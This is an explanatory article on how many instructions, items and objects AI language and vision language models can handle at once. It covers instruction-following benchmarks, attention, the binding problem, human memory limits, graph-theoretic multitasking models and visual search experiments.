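# How many goals, instructions and context items an AI model can hold at once

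## What it means for a model to hold several things at once

A neural network is a program built from many simple units, and training on examples sets the strengths of the connections between them. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks that continue a text piece by piece; vision language models also take images. These models lose accuracy when they must handle several objects, facts or instructions at the same time. The number of such items is the load. Capacity is the load at which accuracy falls below a stated level, so it depends on both that level and the task. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, gave GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, lists of rules for replacing one word with another in a meaningless text. At a level of 95% correct replacements, the model's capacity was 37 or 38 rules, but only 18 or 19 when the text was as full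 as possible of words to replace.

In a typical failure from *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, wrote a blog post with at least four bullet points when the prompt asked for exactly two. The prompt, for a post about sleeping well, also required at least six letters "m", at least two placeholders in square brackets and at least 400 words, and it banned the words "reason" and "review". GPT-4o follows a bullet-point rule 88% of the time when that is the only rule in the prompt. Across the whole benchmark, it followed 94% of rules given singly and 85% of rules given ten at a time. A typical answer to a ten-rule prompt therefore kept eight or nine rules, and only 21% of answers kept all ten. The researchers had removed conflicting rules, and a program checked every rule.

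Later models show the same decline. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested fifteen models, of which GPT-5.5 was the strongest. It met a single constraint 98.4% of the time. When given eight constraints, it met each one 80.2% of the time, and when given ten, 68.2% of the time. Some of these constraints are much harder than a bullet count (one requires sentence lengths that form a palindrome), so the figures do not show that GPT-5.5 is worse than GPT-4o.

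GPT-4o's performance fell for two reasons, interference between rules and the accumulation of errors. It followed each rule 94% of the time when the rule was given alone, but only 85% of the time when other rules were present, because the rules interfered with one another. The further fall from 85% to 21% perfect answers is an accumulation of errors, which would occur even if no rule affected any other. Multiplying the 85% rates together gives 20%, almost exactly what Harada and colleagues observed. If each rule had kept its 94% rate, the same calculation would give about 54%.

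A model can also break rules in a stack because they contradict each other, which more capacity would not fix. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) describes an answer in which GPT-5-mini broke four of eight rules. It had obeyed the rule to write valid JSON, a strict data format that leaves no place for a Markdown heading or a bare closing line that begins "Summary:". Anand and Chattaraj also count a lower-case rule among those that conflicted with JSON, which is less clear-cut, since JSON permits lower-case keys.

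### Tokens, attention and the context window

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers that is typically thousands long. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which a stack of layers revises these vectors step by step. The vector at each token position is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds its own result to it. Its width is fixed, so everything the model computes about a position (which word is there, what it refers to, which rule it belongs to) has to share the same numbers.

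A transformer moves information between positions through attention. At the current position, a layer computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector at each earlier token. Better matches get larger weights, and the weights add up to one. Attention then returns the weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors. The model thus keeps a separate key and value for every token it has read, so the seventh rule in a prompt does not overwrite the record of the third. But the rules can interfere with each other when the model reads them back. If many keys resemble the one that matters, the weight spreads over all of them, and attention returns a mixture of their values in one vector of fixed width.

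The context window is the largest number of tokens a model accepts as input. Each token in it gets a record, but a later query may not find the right one. Kutomanov describes a benchmark that tests this, NoLiMa, in which the question and the sentence that answers it share no wording, so the model has to connect them by meaning. Thirteen models with claimed windows of at least 128,000 tokens did well on inputs of under a thousand. At 32,000 tokens, a quarter of the advertised length or less, eleven of them scored below half of their own short-input accuracy. These models were of GPT-4o's generation, and current models may well do better, but a model's ability to accept an input is still distinct from its ability to use it.

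### The binding problem

Suppose a network has found every feature in a scene. It still has to keep track of which feature belongs to which object, or which value to which name. This is binding, and a short calculation shows how a network can lose it. Let the vectors *r*, *b*, *s* and *c* stand for red, blue, square and circle, and let the network store a scene as the sum of its features:

- red square and blue circle: (*r* + *s*) + (*b* + *c*)
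- blue square and red circle: (*b* + *s*) + (*r* + *c*)

Addition ignores order, so the two sums are the same vector, which is (1, 1, 1, 1) if each feature has one unit. No later layer, however large, can recover the pairing, because the vector does not contain it. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) uses the same two scenes to explain why an observer needs binding. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) traces the problem to Frank Rosenblatt in 1961 and describes what remains without binding as an "indiscriminate bag of features". The problem is also called the superposition catastrophe (*A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I*, 2021).

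Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) quantified this idea in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*. Their feature code records which features occur in a scene, and their object code records which combinations of features occur as objects. The object code determines the feature code, but not the other way round. The binding information in a representation *Z* is the mutual information *I*(*O*; *Z*), the number of bits by which *Z* reduces uncertainty about the object code *O*. If the two scenes above are the only possibilities and equally likely, that uncertainty is one bit, and the summed vector removes none of it. A code that records only which features are present leaves even more uncertainty once other scenes are possible, because with two colours and two shapes, seven different sets of objects contain all four features.

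The sum is an example of a compositional code, which reuses the same unit for every object that has a given feature. A conjunctive code avoids the confusion by giving each combination of features its own unit, so the red square and the blue circle activate two units and the swapped scene activates two different ones. However, a conjunctive code needs many more units. For 10 colours and 10 shapes, a compositional code needs 10 + 10 = 20 units and a conjunctive code needs 10 × 10 = 100. Adding 10 sizes raises the counts to 30 and 1,000. A conjunctive code also generalises less well, because its unit for a purple hexagon is untrained if the network has never seen one, whereas a compositional code already has units for purple and hexagon. *Binding via Reconstruction Clustering* (2015) describes the same trade-off. Representations that reuse features are far smaller and generalise better, but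 they become ambiguous as soon as two of them overlap.

One can also bind a colour to a shape by multiplying every number in the colour vector by every number in the shape vector, then adding up the resulting tables for the objects in the scene. The tables for the two scenes differ by (*r* − *b*)(*s* − *c*)ᵀ, which is zero only if the colours or the shapes are identical. But two vectors of ten numbers each produce a table of a hundred, so this code is no longer smaller than the conjunctive code.

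Trained networks seem to rely more on compositional codes than on conjunctive ones. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) compares the internal representations of Qwen2.5-VL, a vision language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with the pattern of similarities that each pure code would produce. The correlation was 0.93 for the compositional pattern and 0.63 for the conjunctive one. The lower figure is not negligible, but part of it may arise because two objects with identical features look alike under either code. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) reach a similar view from models' errors in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*. They argue that binding errors, such as reporting a red square when the image contains a green square and a red circle, imply that objects share feature representations.

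A transformer can also keep objects separate by representing them in different tokens. Huang and colleagues examined Vision Transformers, which cut an image into patches, give each patch a token, and add one token that summarises the whole image. In scenes with several objects, the summary token held less than half of the binding information, while the full set of patch tokens held nearly all of it.

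### Limits in human memory

Much of the vocabulary here comes from psychology. In 1956 George Miller put the span of short-term memory at about seven units, plus or minus two. A typical task is to hear a list of digits and repeat it in order. The units are meaningful groups, so someone who recognises 1066, 1789 and 1917 as dates has three things to remember rather than twelve digits. According to Kutomanov, Miller was more interested in this grouping than in the number seven, which he regarded as a coincidence. More than forty years later, Nelson Cowan used a large body of data to estimate the central capacity of short-term memory at about four units, with a range of three to five. This lower figure applies when people have little chance to group the items or rehearse them silently.

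A language model can copy out a list of a hundred digits, so neither number applies to it, but the competing explanations of the human limit apply rather better. On the slot account, memory has a fixed number of independent places, each holding one item. Somebody with four slots who sees eight items keeps four of them, however they are arranged. Peters and Kriegeskorte (2021), in *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks*, describe a closely related idea, the object file, in which the visual system selects a few objects and maintains a record of each, even while the object is hidden behind something else. On the resource account, memory is a single supply divided among all the items. As the number of items grows, each gets a smaller share, and people remember its colour or position less precisely. On the interference account, the limit arises because items disturb one another,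 and they do so more the closer they are.

Franconeri, Alvarez and Cavanagh (2013) reviewed the evidence in *Flexible cognitive resources* and favoured interference as the explanation. Early experiments had supported slots because the number of objects mattered, but not the number of features per object. Later experiments showed that people trade quantity against precision, which a plain slot model cannot produce. Defenders of the slot model amended it, for instance by letting a person store the same object in several slots and average the copies. Resource models predict the trade-off, but Franconeri and colleagues object that they are too flexible to predict how many items a person will store or how precisely.

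Their own proposal starts from the map-like layout of many brain areas, where activity for one item suppresses activity around it. If this suppression causes the limit, moving items further apart should raise it, and it does. People can follow only one or two moving objects on a screen when the objects are close together, but eight or nine when they are far apart. Two tracking tasks also barely interfere with each other when they are side by side, so that each hemisphere processes one, but they do interfere when one is above the other. A fixed number of slots explains neither result. The evidence is strongest for locations, and the three psychologists concede that meanings or task rules may not lie on any such map. They also complain that words like "capacity", "resources" and "load" merely "relabel the effect without explaining why it occurs", a complaint that applies equally to language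 models.

Each account has a rough counterpart in a transformer. The model keeps a separate record for each token, and these records resemble a very large set of slots. Attention weights must add up to one, so they are a divisible resource. Features that overlap in the residual stream can interfere with each other.

### How an item goes missing

When a model misses one of ten items, it may never have stored that item. If so, no later question will retrieve it, and a probe, a small classifier trained to read the item from the model's internal vectors, won't detect it. But a probe can also miss a stored item because the probe is too simple, so its result is only a lower bound on what the vectors contain. This is why Huang and colleagues compared several kinds of probe, from linear ones to deep networks.

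A model may also hold an item but retrieve a different one. The usual sign is a wrong answer that comes from the input itself, such as an outdated value or an attribute of a neighbouring item. In that case, making the right item easier to retrieve should help. Kutomanov reports such a case from MMMT-IF, a benchmark of conversations about images in which requirements on the answers accumulate over up to twenty turns. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share that models fulfilled by 22.3 percentage points on average. The gain shows that the models could meet many of the requirements they had been missing, but it does not prove that the old records were intact, because the repetition also creates new ones.

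The remaining possibility is that the model handled each item separately, with a small risk of error each time, and the errors added up. If so, failing one rule should be only weakly related to failing another. Vasileva checked 601 pairs of constraints and found an average correlation between failures of 0.067, where zero means no association. Interference is still possible, because a load that lowers every rule's success rate by the same amount leaves the failures uncorrelated. Testing for it also requires comparing each rule's success rate under load with its rate alone, which the GPT-4o figures allow.

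Which of these failures dominates depends partly on whether the items are processed in parallel or one at a time. Items processed in parallel share the same units and can get mixed up. Serial processing gives each item the units to itself, but is limited by the time available, the need to keep one's place, and the chance of a slip at each step. People show both limits. Campbell and colleagues cite studies in which observers can judge only four to six objects at a glance, although they can count a very large number one by one. When people have to answer too fast to attend to objects in turn, they begin to report combinations that were not there.

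A language model handles several things in parallel when it processes them in a single pass through its fixed number of layers. To handle them serially, it usually writes out intermediate steps, which become new tokens the model can attend to. Harada and colleagues tested o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, at three settings of reasoning effort. The share of answers that followed all ten writing rules rose from 53% at low effort to 64% at medium and 78% at high. On a coding task with six style rules, the share fell from 18% at low effort to 15% at medium, then rose to 37% at high.

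## Networks whose tasks share hidden units

In the Stroop task, a person sees a colour word in coloured ink and has to name the ink's colour. If the word GREEN appears in red ink, the correct answer is "red", but the habit of reading interferes, so people answer more slowly and make more mistakes than when the word and the ink agree. Jonathan Cohen, Sebastian Musslick and colleagues have developed a general account of multitasking from cases like this one. In *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control* (2021), Musslick and Cohen argue that people can do only a few demanding tasks at once because the tasks share representations in the brain, and that the brain shares them because sharing makes new tasks quicker to learn.

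In this account, a task is a consistent mapping from one kind of stimulus, such as ink colour, to one kind of response, such as speech. A neural network's hidden units sit between its inputs and outputs and encode the features of the stimulus that matter for the response. If two tasks use the same hidden units but require different patterns of activity there, the patterns mix, which is called cross-talk, and either response may go wrong.

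Many older theories instead assume that every demanding task requires one central mechanism. In some theories, this mechanism serves one task at a time, like the processor of an early computer. In others, tasks share it. Musslick and Cohen find this hard to reconcile with how much the brain does in parallel. For example, the brain combines hundreds of visual features into one object, and people can walk and talk at the same time. In their view, mental control prevents cross-talk by holding one task back until another has finished.

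The theory that tasks interfere because they share many small resources is hard to test, since a psychologist can propose another resource whenever two tasks unexpectedly disturb each other. A network model is easier to check because researchers can record the activity that each task produces in the same units and measure how strongly the patterns correlate.

### Tasks as edges in a graph

Building on earlier work by the Princeton group, Alon, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Multitasking*, turned the account into a problem about graphs. Each kind of stimulus is a node on the left, each kind of response is a node on the right, and each task is an edge from one to the other. In the simplest case, all tasks that start from the same input node use the same hidden units. Two tasks can run together safely only if they meet two conditions:

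- They have no node in common. Naming the ink and reading the word aloud fail this condition, because both need the voice.
- No third task connects the input of one to the output of the other. Suppose someone names the ink aloud while pointing to a label that matches the word. These tasks have different inputs and different outputs, but reading aloud connects the word to the voice. Once the word is active in the hidden units and the voice is engaged, reading starts by itself and interferes with naming the colour.

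A set of edges that meets the first condition is a matching. If it also meets the second, it is an induced matching, and the network can run all the tasks in the set at once. The table covers a network with three inputs and three outputs, which is small enough to check by hand. In the table, "1–2" means the task from input 1 to output 2.

| Tasks the network has learned | Most tasks it can run at once | Most it can run out of 1–1, 2–2 and 3–3 |
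|---|---|---|
| 1–1, 2–2, 3–3 | 3 | 3 |
| the same, plus 1–2 | 2 | 2 |
| the same, plus 1–2, 2–3 and 3–1 | 2 | 1 |
| all nine | 1 | 1 |

Tasks 1–1, 2–2 and 3–3 are separate edges, so all three can run at once. Adding task 1–2 links 1–1 and 2–2, so the network can then run only one of them alongside 3–3. Once the network has learned all nine tasks, any two that use different nodes are connected by a third, and the number that can run at once falls from three to one.

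Petri, Musslick and colleagues (2017), in *Universal limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures*, tested whether such a graph predicts what a trained network can do. They trained 480 small networks on 4 to 30 tasks each. Each network received a stimulus and a signal for each requested task. After training, they averaged the activity that each task produced in the hidden and output layers, and counted two tasks as sharing a node if their patterns correlated above 0.8. They reconstructed the graph from these correlations. The size of its largest induced matching agreed almost perfectly with the largest number of tasks that the network could run together at 90% accuracy.

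However, Petri and colleagues fixed some connections in advance so that tasks with the same input would have similar patterns across the hidden units. The experiment therefore supports the claim that sharing limits capacity, but it does not show how much sharing a network would develop by itself.

### How capacity falls as sharing increases

The third row of the table shows a weakness in the usual measure of capacity. That network can run two tasks at once, such as 1–1 and 2–3, but it can run only one of 1–1, 2–2 and 3–3 at a time. Alon and colleagues therefore defined capacity by the worst case. For each matching of *k* tasks, they find the largest fraction that can run together, and the capacity α(*k*) is the smallest of these fractions. In the third row, α(3) is one third.

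Their main theorem relates this capacity to the degree *d*, the number of tasks that use each node. In any network with *n* inputs and *n* outputs where every node has degree *d*, some matching of *n* tasks contains at most 9*n*/√*d* that can run together. The constant 9 makes the bound uninformative for small networks, since at *d* = 81 the limit is still all *n* tasks. At *d* = 10,000, the limit is 9% of them.

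The proof works by counting. A graph of this kind has at least (*d*/*e*)ⁿ matchings of *n* tasks, where *e* is about 2.718. There are far fewer large groups of tasks that can run together, and each group is part of only a limited number of these matchings. If the group size exceeds the bound, there are too few groups for every matching to contain one.

When the degree varies between nodes, Alon and colleagues prove a weaker bound, proportional to the cube root of (log *n*)/*d*, where *d* is now the average degree. Capacity must therefore approach zero if the average degree grows faster than log *n*. Petri and colleagues add that, among networks with the same average overlap, those with more uneven overlap have a higher capacity.

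The trade-off need not apply to small requests. Alon and colleagues construct networks of any degree *d* in which at least half of the requested tasks can always run together, as long as the request is no larger than roughly log *n*/log *d*. These networks are locally sparse, so a few tasks chosen from a very large network have few links among themselves. No network in which a third task links two others can guarantee more than half, because if exactly those two are requested, only one can run at a time.

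Petri and colleagues found that the largest set of compatible tasks a network can run at once grows in proportion to the network's size, but that the expected number it can run grows much more slowly when the requests are unpredictable.

The bound on capacity is tighter in deeper networks. Each task is a path through all the layers, and two tasks can run at once only if no link connects their paths at any step. For a network with *r* layers of nodes and degree *d*, the bound shrinks roughly as 1/*d*^(1−1/*r*). Multiplying the degree by 100 therefore cuts the bound to a tenth with two layers and to about a thirtieth with four. Alon and colleagues conclude that worst-case interference is greater with more than two layers than with two, but they leave open whether each additional layer increases it.

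### Learning speed against multitasking

A network can avoid cross-talk by giving each task its own hidden units. With three inputs and three outputs, it would need nine sets of hidden units instead of three, and could then run at once any three tasks that have different inputs and outputs. In *Multitasking Capability Versus Learning Efficiency in Neural Network Architectures*, Musslick, Saxe and colleagues (2017) asked why a brain would share hidden units instead. Their simulations and mathematical analysis of simple networks showed that sharing speeds up learning. Practice at naming a colour improves the hidden code for colour, which also helps with pressing a key for that colour. With separate units, each task has to develop its own code from scratch.

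Machine-learning engineers use the same benefit in multi-task learning, where they train a network on several related tasks. The network usually performs one task at a time during this training, so nothing pushes it to separate them. If it has to perform several tasks in the same pass, shared units cause errors, and training gradually separates the tasks.

Ravi, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask*, extended this result from networks with one hidden layer to deep convolutional networks, which process images through many layers of small filters. Their network controlled a simulated drone over an ocean with whales, dolphins and boats. The drone received a satellite position and a camera image, and it could report either a location in the image or a type of object. Each pairing of an input with an output is a task,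 so there are four tasks. For example, the drone could find a satellite position in the image while identifying the object on camera. These two tasks use different inputs and outputs, but the other two tasks connect each one's input to the other's output, so the pair interferes if the network's tasks share hidden units. They found the same trade-off between learning speed and multitasking as in the simpler networks, and could shift it by training the network on its tasks singly or together.

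Whether an agent should separate its tasks depends on how long it will use them. Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiency of learning vs. processing*, calculate the break-even point. On each trial the agent has to do *m* tasks, and each correct answer earns one unit of reward. With separate representations, it can do them all at once. With shared ones, it does them in turn and loses *C* units on the second task, 2*C* on the third, and so on. Both strategies earn the same when *C* equals

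*C*\* = 2 E[*m*] (1 − *S*_sep / *S*_shared) / E[*m*(*m* − 1)]

where E stands for an average over trials. *S*_sep and *S*_shared are the numbers of correct answers per task that the two strategies would collect over the whole period, with later answers counting for less if the agent is impatient. If doing tasks in turn costs less than *C*\*, the agent should share.

Sagiv and colleagues ran simulations in which 70% of trials required one task, and 10% each required two, three or four. The formula then reduces to *C*\* = 1.6 × (1 − *S*_sep / *S*_shared). Suppose the agent reaches 50% accuracy after 200 trials with shared representations and after 400 with separate ones, and then soon approaches 100%. Over 1,000 trials, it gives about 800 correct answers per task with shared representations and 600 with separate ones, so sharing is better unless *C* exceeds 0.4. Over 10,000 trials, the totals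 are about 9,800 and 9,600, and the threshold falls to about 0.03. An agent that will use its skills for a long time should therefore learn separate representations even if working serially carries only a small penalty.

Sagiv and colleagues also simulated an agent that had to estimate its own learning speed and how often several tasks would arrive together. Across a wide range of conditions, it gave up better multitasking later in order to learn faster at first. But they assumed the learning curves, including the advantage of sharing hidden units, rather than deriving them from a network. Ravi and colleagues partly addressed this by having their agent estimate future rewards from its network's actual progress, without knowing the penalty for serial work in advance. The agent successfully adapted its training to different environments.

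The account also predicts that people should come to represent tasks more separately as they practise them together. When the stimuli for two tasks appear in quick succession, people respond late to the second, but practising the tasks together can reduce or even remove the delay. Defenders of a central bottleneck suggest that people learn to treat the pair as one larger task. Musslick and Cohen reply that this doesn't explain why the improvement transfers to related tasks. Better scheduling could also explain the transfer, but two findings favour separate representations. The benefit extends only to similar tasks, and how separately brain activity represents the tasks predicts how much people improve.

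### Capacity limits as a cost of compositional codes

Musslick and Cohen apply the same reasoning to the binding of features to objects. A conjunctive code, which has its own units for each combination of features, keeps objects separate just as separate hidden units do for tasks. If the brain uses a compositional code instead, attention can serve the same function as control over tasks by keeping only one object's features active at a time.

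Frankland, Webb and Cohen call this trade-off the "curse of compositionality". They argue that the human mind is optimised to generalise efficiently, which limits how much it can process at once. To generalise, a mind must represent similar things in similar ways, but similar representations are easier to confuse. Each additional item makes it more likely that two are similar enough to be mixed up.

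They use this argument to explain why people remember only a few items, count only a few objects at a glance, and reliably rank only a few stimuli, such as tones of different pitch. Miller had thought that the similarity between these limits might be a coincidence, hence the title of a later draft by Frankland, Webb and colleagues, *No Coincidence, George*. Their model reproduces classic error rates and response times in memory tasks. This is good evidence that confusion between similar items can produce such limits. It is weaker evidence that the brain has these limits because it uses codes that help it generalise, since a code could be just as confusable for other reasons.

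### The trade-off between generalisation and identification

In *Bound by semanticity*, Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025) turn this argument into formulas. They consider a model that compares stimuli in some space, such as colours on a colour wheel. The model's semantic resolution, ε, is the greatest distance at which it can register similarity. Stimuli farther apart than ε all look equally dissimilar, apart from noise. The name is slightly misleading, because a larger ε makes nearby stimuli harder to tell apart.

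In each of two tests, the model receives several stimuli and then one more, the probe. In the generalisation test, it must choose the stimulus nearest to the probe. In the identification test, the probe is a copy of one of the stimuli, and the model must choose that one. The probability of choosing a stimulus is its similarity to the probe divided by the sum of all the stimuli's similarities to the probe.

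In the simplest version, similarity is 1 within a distance of ε and 0 beyond it. Let *b* be the fraction of the space that lies within ε of any given point. For two stimuli, the probabilities of success in generalisation (*p*_S) and identification (*p*_I) are

- *p*_S = 1/2 + *b* − *b*²
- *p*_I = 1 − *b*/2

The second formula follows from how often the model has to guess. One stimulus matches the probe exactly, and the other lies within ε of it with probability *b*. When both are within ε, the model guesses and is wrong half the time, which lowers its accuracy by *b*/2.

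In the generalisation test, the model answers correctly if exactly one stimulus lies within ε of the probe, which happens with probability 2*b*(1 − *b*). If both or neither do, it guesses. Adding up the cases gives the first formula. Generalisation is best at *b* = 1/2, where the probabilities of correct generalisation and correct identification are both 75%. Below this point, a larger ε improves generalisation but harms identification, and above it, a larger ε harms both. Generalisation suffers further if stimuli cluster in some parts of the space.

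With *n* stimuli, the identification formula becomes

*p*_I = [1 − (1 − *b*)ⁿ] / (*nb*)

The results depend heavily on *b*:

| *b* | Generalisation, 2 stimuli | Identification, 2 stimuli | 4 stimuli | 10 stimuli | 100 stimuli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 47% | 20% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 59% | 95% | 86% | 65% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 51% | 99.5% | 98.5% | 96% | 63% |

For large *n*, about *nb* stimuli lie within ε of the probe and the model has to guess among them, so its accuracy approaches 1/(*nb*). Nurisso and colleagues call this a sharp 1/*n* collapse, but the accuracy of random guessing also declines as 1/*n*. The table shows that a model with a small *b* can handle many stimuli before its accuracy collapses, but it generalises poorly when there are few. A small *b* matters less with more stimuli, because at least one is likely to lie near the probe. At *b* = 0.1, generalisation falls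 from 59% with two stimuli to 48% with four, then rises to 54% with ten.

Nurisso and colleagues first tested the theory on a small network with 50 inputs, one for each point on a circle, and 10 hidden units. When they trained it to reproduce its input, identification improved but generalisation did not. When they trained it to judge which of two points was nearer to a third, both improved at first, then generalisation declined while identification kept improving. The network had developed a finite resolution during training. It gave distant points opposing codes, and because its output units turn negative values into zero, it treated all distant pairs as equally dissimilar. Similarity fell steadily with distance, so the simple formulas, which assume a single step, matched the results only roughly. A version for a steady decline fitted well.

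They then trained a convolutional network, ResNet-50, on photographs of 200 bird species. It had to recognise a species and judge which of two species was the closer evolutionary relative of a third. Giving more weight to evolutionary relationships generally improved generalisation and worsened identification. But at one setting of the similarity threshold, the network did better on both than one trained only to identify birds. This is consistent with the theory, which limits the best possible combinations of the two scores. A network below that limit can still improve on both.

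The study tested two vision language models, Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion). When asked which of four shapes was closest to a red cross, they were reliable if the cross was near a shape and much less so if it was far from all of them. In another test, the models saw between 4 and 12 coloured squares and had to find the one matching a target. Accuracy fell as the number of squares grew, and the identification formula fitted the decline in both models. Since the researchers chose *b* to fit each curve, this is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance. As a further check, the scores that the models gave to wrong answers fell with distance in colour from the target and then levelled off, as a finite resolution would imply.

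Three language models with between 2 and 7 billion parameters fitted the theory less well. Nurisso and colleagues told them when various people were born and asked who was born closest to a given year. The answers suggested a resolution of about 70 to 80 years. In a further test, they listed up to 100 people with birth years between 800 and 1599 and asked who was born in one of the listed years. The models did well, and their accuracy declined slowly as the list grew. With the resolution from the first test, *b* would have been about 0.19, and the formula would have predicted only about 5% correct answers for 100 people. Nurisso and colleagues interpret differences between the models as differences in ε. A simpler explanation for the high accuracy is that the models matched the digits of the year directly and had to judge how close two years were only in the first test.

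### What the assumptions leave out

The graph model treats any two tasks as either compatible or not, even though naming an ink colour causes no conflict when the word names that colour. Musslick and Cohen acknowledge that networks share representations to varying degrees, and that this overlap changes with practice. A link in the graph therefore marks a risk of error without measuring how large the error will be. Petri and colleagues had to choose two cut-offs, a correlation of 0.8 and an accuracy of 90%, to turn graded activity into a count of tasks.

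It is also unclear whether following several instructions counts as multitasking in this sense. In the graph model, tasks that run together must have different outputs, but ten rules for a blog post all apply to the same text. Taken literally, the graph model would allow only one rule at a time, yet GPT-4o followed more than eight out of ten on average in tests by Harada and colleagues. Petri and colleagues distinguish between running independent processes side by side and combining many constraints into one result. Writing under several rules is closer to combining constraints, where shared representations are often useful.

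The formulas in *Bound by semanticity* assume that representations are not compositional, so they do not cover the codes that Frankland, Webb and Cohen hold responsible for capacity limits. They do show that overlapping representations are enough to cause such limits, even when no features need to be bound together. This result also depends on limited precision. If similarity falls exponentially with distance and the model can compute even very small values exactly, a steep enough decline makes both generalisation and identification almost perfect.

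The largest omission in the graph model is attention. The model's pathways are fixed, so an active input can drive every output it connects to, wanted or not. A transformer calculates for each input how much information moves from one token to another, and can keep two items apart even if the weights would allow a connection between them. It also applies the same weights at every token position, so training on one item can improve the processing of all others, as in a network with shared units, while each item keeps its own activity. This weakens the link between fast learning and cross-talk that Musslick and Cohen's account depends on. Cross-talk can still arise when one position has to combine several items, because they then share a single vector.

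## Counting and finding objects in images

Vision language models are useful for studying interference because researchers can vary how alike the objects in a picture are without changing their number. Campbell and colleagues did this in 2024, when they asked models to find an object, count objects and describe a scene. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4V and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5. Newer models, some of which do far better, have replaced all four.

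### Finding an object

People find a green circle as quickly among fifty red circles as among five. Finding a green L among red Ls and green Ts takes longer with every added letter, because no single feature distinguishes the target. Psychologists call the easy task feature search and the hard one conjunction search. According to *I Spy With My Model's Eye* (2025), such tasks are useful because the experimenter can vary the number of objects separately from the features they share.

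Campbell and colleagues showed the models pictures with 4 to 50 distractors, and half of the pictures also contained the target. In feature search, the models made no mistakes, however many distractors there were. In conjunction search, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects, and their accuracy dropped substantially with more objects. The same happened with three-dimensional spheres and cubes instead of flat letters.

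Adding up features, as in the red square and blue circle example, shows why the tasks differ. In feature search, the sum contains green only if the target is present, so a model can answer without knowing which object is green. In conjunction search, the distractors include red, green, L and T, so the sum contains the same four features with or without a green L. The model therefore has to know which colour goes with which shape.

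The models' mistakes only partly fit this explanation. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, had GPT-4o look for a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 letters, it was right half the time, no better than guessing, and nearly all its errors were missed targets. If GPT-4o had combined the red of an L with the shape of a T, it would have reported targets that were not there. It seems instead to have answered "no" whenever it could not find the combination.

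### Counting

When Campbell and colleagues asked the models to count between 1 and 20 objects, accuracy was very high up to five and dropped sharply from six onward. Four image generators had a similar limit when asked to draw up to ten animals or pieces of food. These limits are close to the largest number of objects that people can count at a glance.

The models counted best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to interference, since identical objects share all their features. However, identical objects can't produce a mix-up of colour and shape, because swapping the colours of two red circles changes nothing. A model can still lose track of which objects it has counted. The models had to describe each object before giving the total, and a list of different objects helps them keep track in a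 way that "red circle" written twelve times does not. The result is therefore better evidence that similar objects interfere with each other than that models match colours to the wrong shapes.

### Describing a scene

For the third task, Campbell and colleagues devised a measure of how likely a scene is to cause binding errors. A feature triplet is a set of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different feature. For example, a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet because the first two share a color and the last two share a shape. The scene contains both yellow and an X, so a model that loses track of which color goes with which shape may report a yellow X.

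Scenes with the same number of objects can contain very different numbers of triplets:

| Four objects | Feature triplets |
|---|---|
| green X, yellow triangle, blue heart, red star | 0 |
| green X, green triangle, green heart, green star | 0 |
| green X, green triangle, yellow triangle, blue heart | 1 |
| green X, green triangle, yellow triangle, yellow X | 4 |

The second row has no triplets even though all four objects are green, because exchanging their colours would change nothing.

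The models had to list the colour and shape of every object in scenes of 8 to 15 objects. Campbell and colleagues counted the changes needed to correct each list. Errors were most frequent in the scenes with the most triplets, whether the objects were flat or three-dimensional. The image generators showed the same pattern when they drew such scenes.

Errors also rose with the number of objects, possibly because each object added another chance of error. But neither independent errors nor a fixed number of slots would explain the effect of triplets, because in both cases the other objects' features wouldn't matter.

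### Can the models see the objects clearly?

The models might perceive small shapes poorly. Perfect feature search is consistent with this, because a patch of green is visible in a blurry picture, while the difference between an L and a T may not be. The effect of triplets is harder to explain this way. A scene with few colours and shapes has many triplets, but it should be easier for a model with poor perception because there are fewer possibilities to tell apart. Poor perception also does not easily explain the image generators' results, since they receive no picture.

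To test whether legibility matters, Wick blurred pictures with 16 or 32 letters until each letter was a smear a few pixels wide. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 still found the target at every level of blur. GPT-5.5 also wrote at least as much reasoning for sharp letters as for slightly blurred ones, so most of its reasoning did not go into making out the shapes. But both models were already good at the task, so the older models that failed it may still have had some trouble seeing the letters.

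Campbell and colleagues also showed models three pairs of objects, either in one picture or in three separate pictures. When asked for every colour and shape, GPT-4V was right 85% of the time with one picture and 100% with three. GPT-4o's accuracy in judging whether two objects had the same colour or shape rose from 88% with one picture to 98% with three. Using separate pictures reduces interference between objects, but it may also give each object more of the model's image tokens, so the improvement could come from less interference, higher resolution or both.

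### Which objects draw the model's attention

Campbell and colleagues could not look inside the commercial models, but Haputhanthri and colleagues examined open ones in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*. To see how Qwen2.5-VL represents objects, they showed it one letter at a time in four colours and four shapes, at 81 positions each, and averaged the model's vectors over the positions. Letters that shared a colour or a shape had moderately similar vectors, as a compositional code predicts. The similarities had a correlation of 0.93 with the compositional pattern and 0.63 with the conjunctive one. The compositional pattern also fitted better throughout the layers of two other models, LLaVA-1.5 (0.83 against 0.56) and Gemma 3 (0.62 against 0.46).

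The researchers then measured Qwen2.5-VL's attention in pictures of 50 objects, one of which was the target. A third of the others shared the target's colour, a third shared its shape, and a third shared neither. The objects that shared a feature with the target drew more attention than those that shared none. This would explain why GPT-4o misses targets, because if attention goes to similar objects, less is left for the target.

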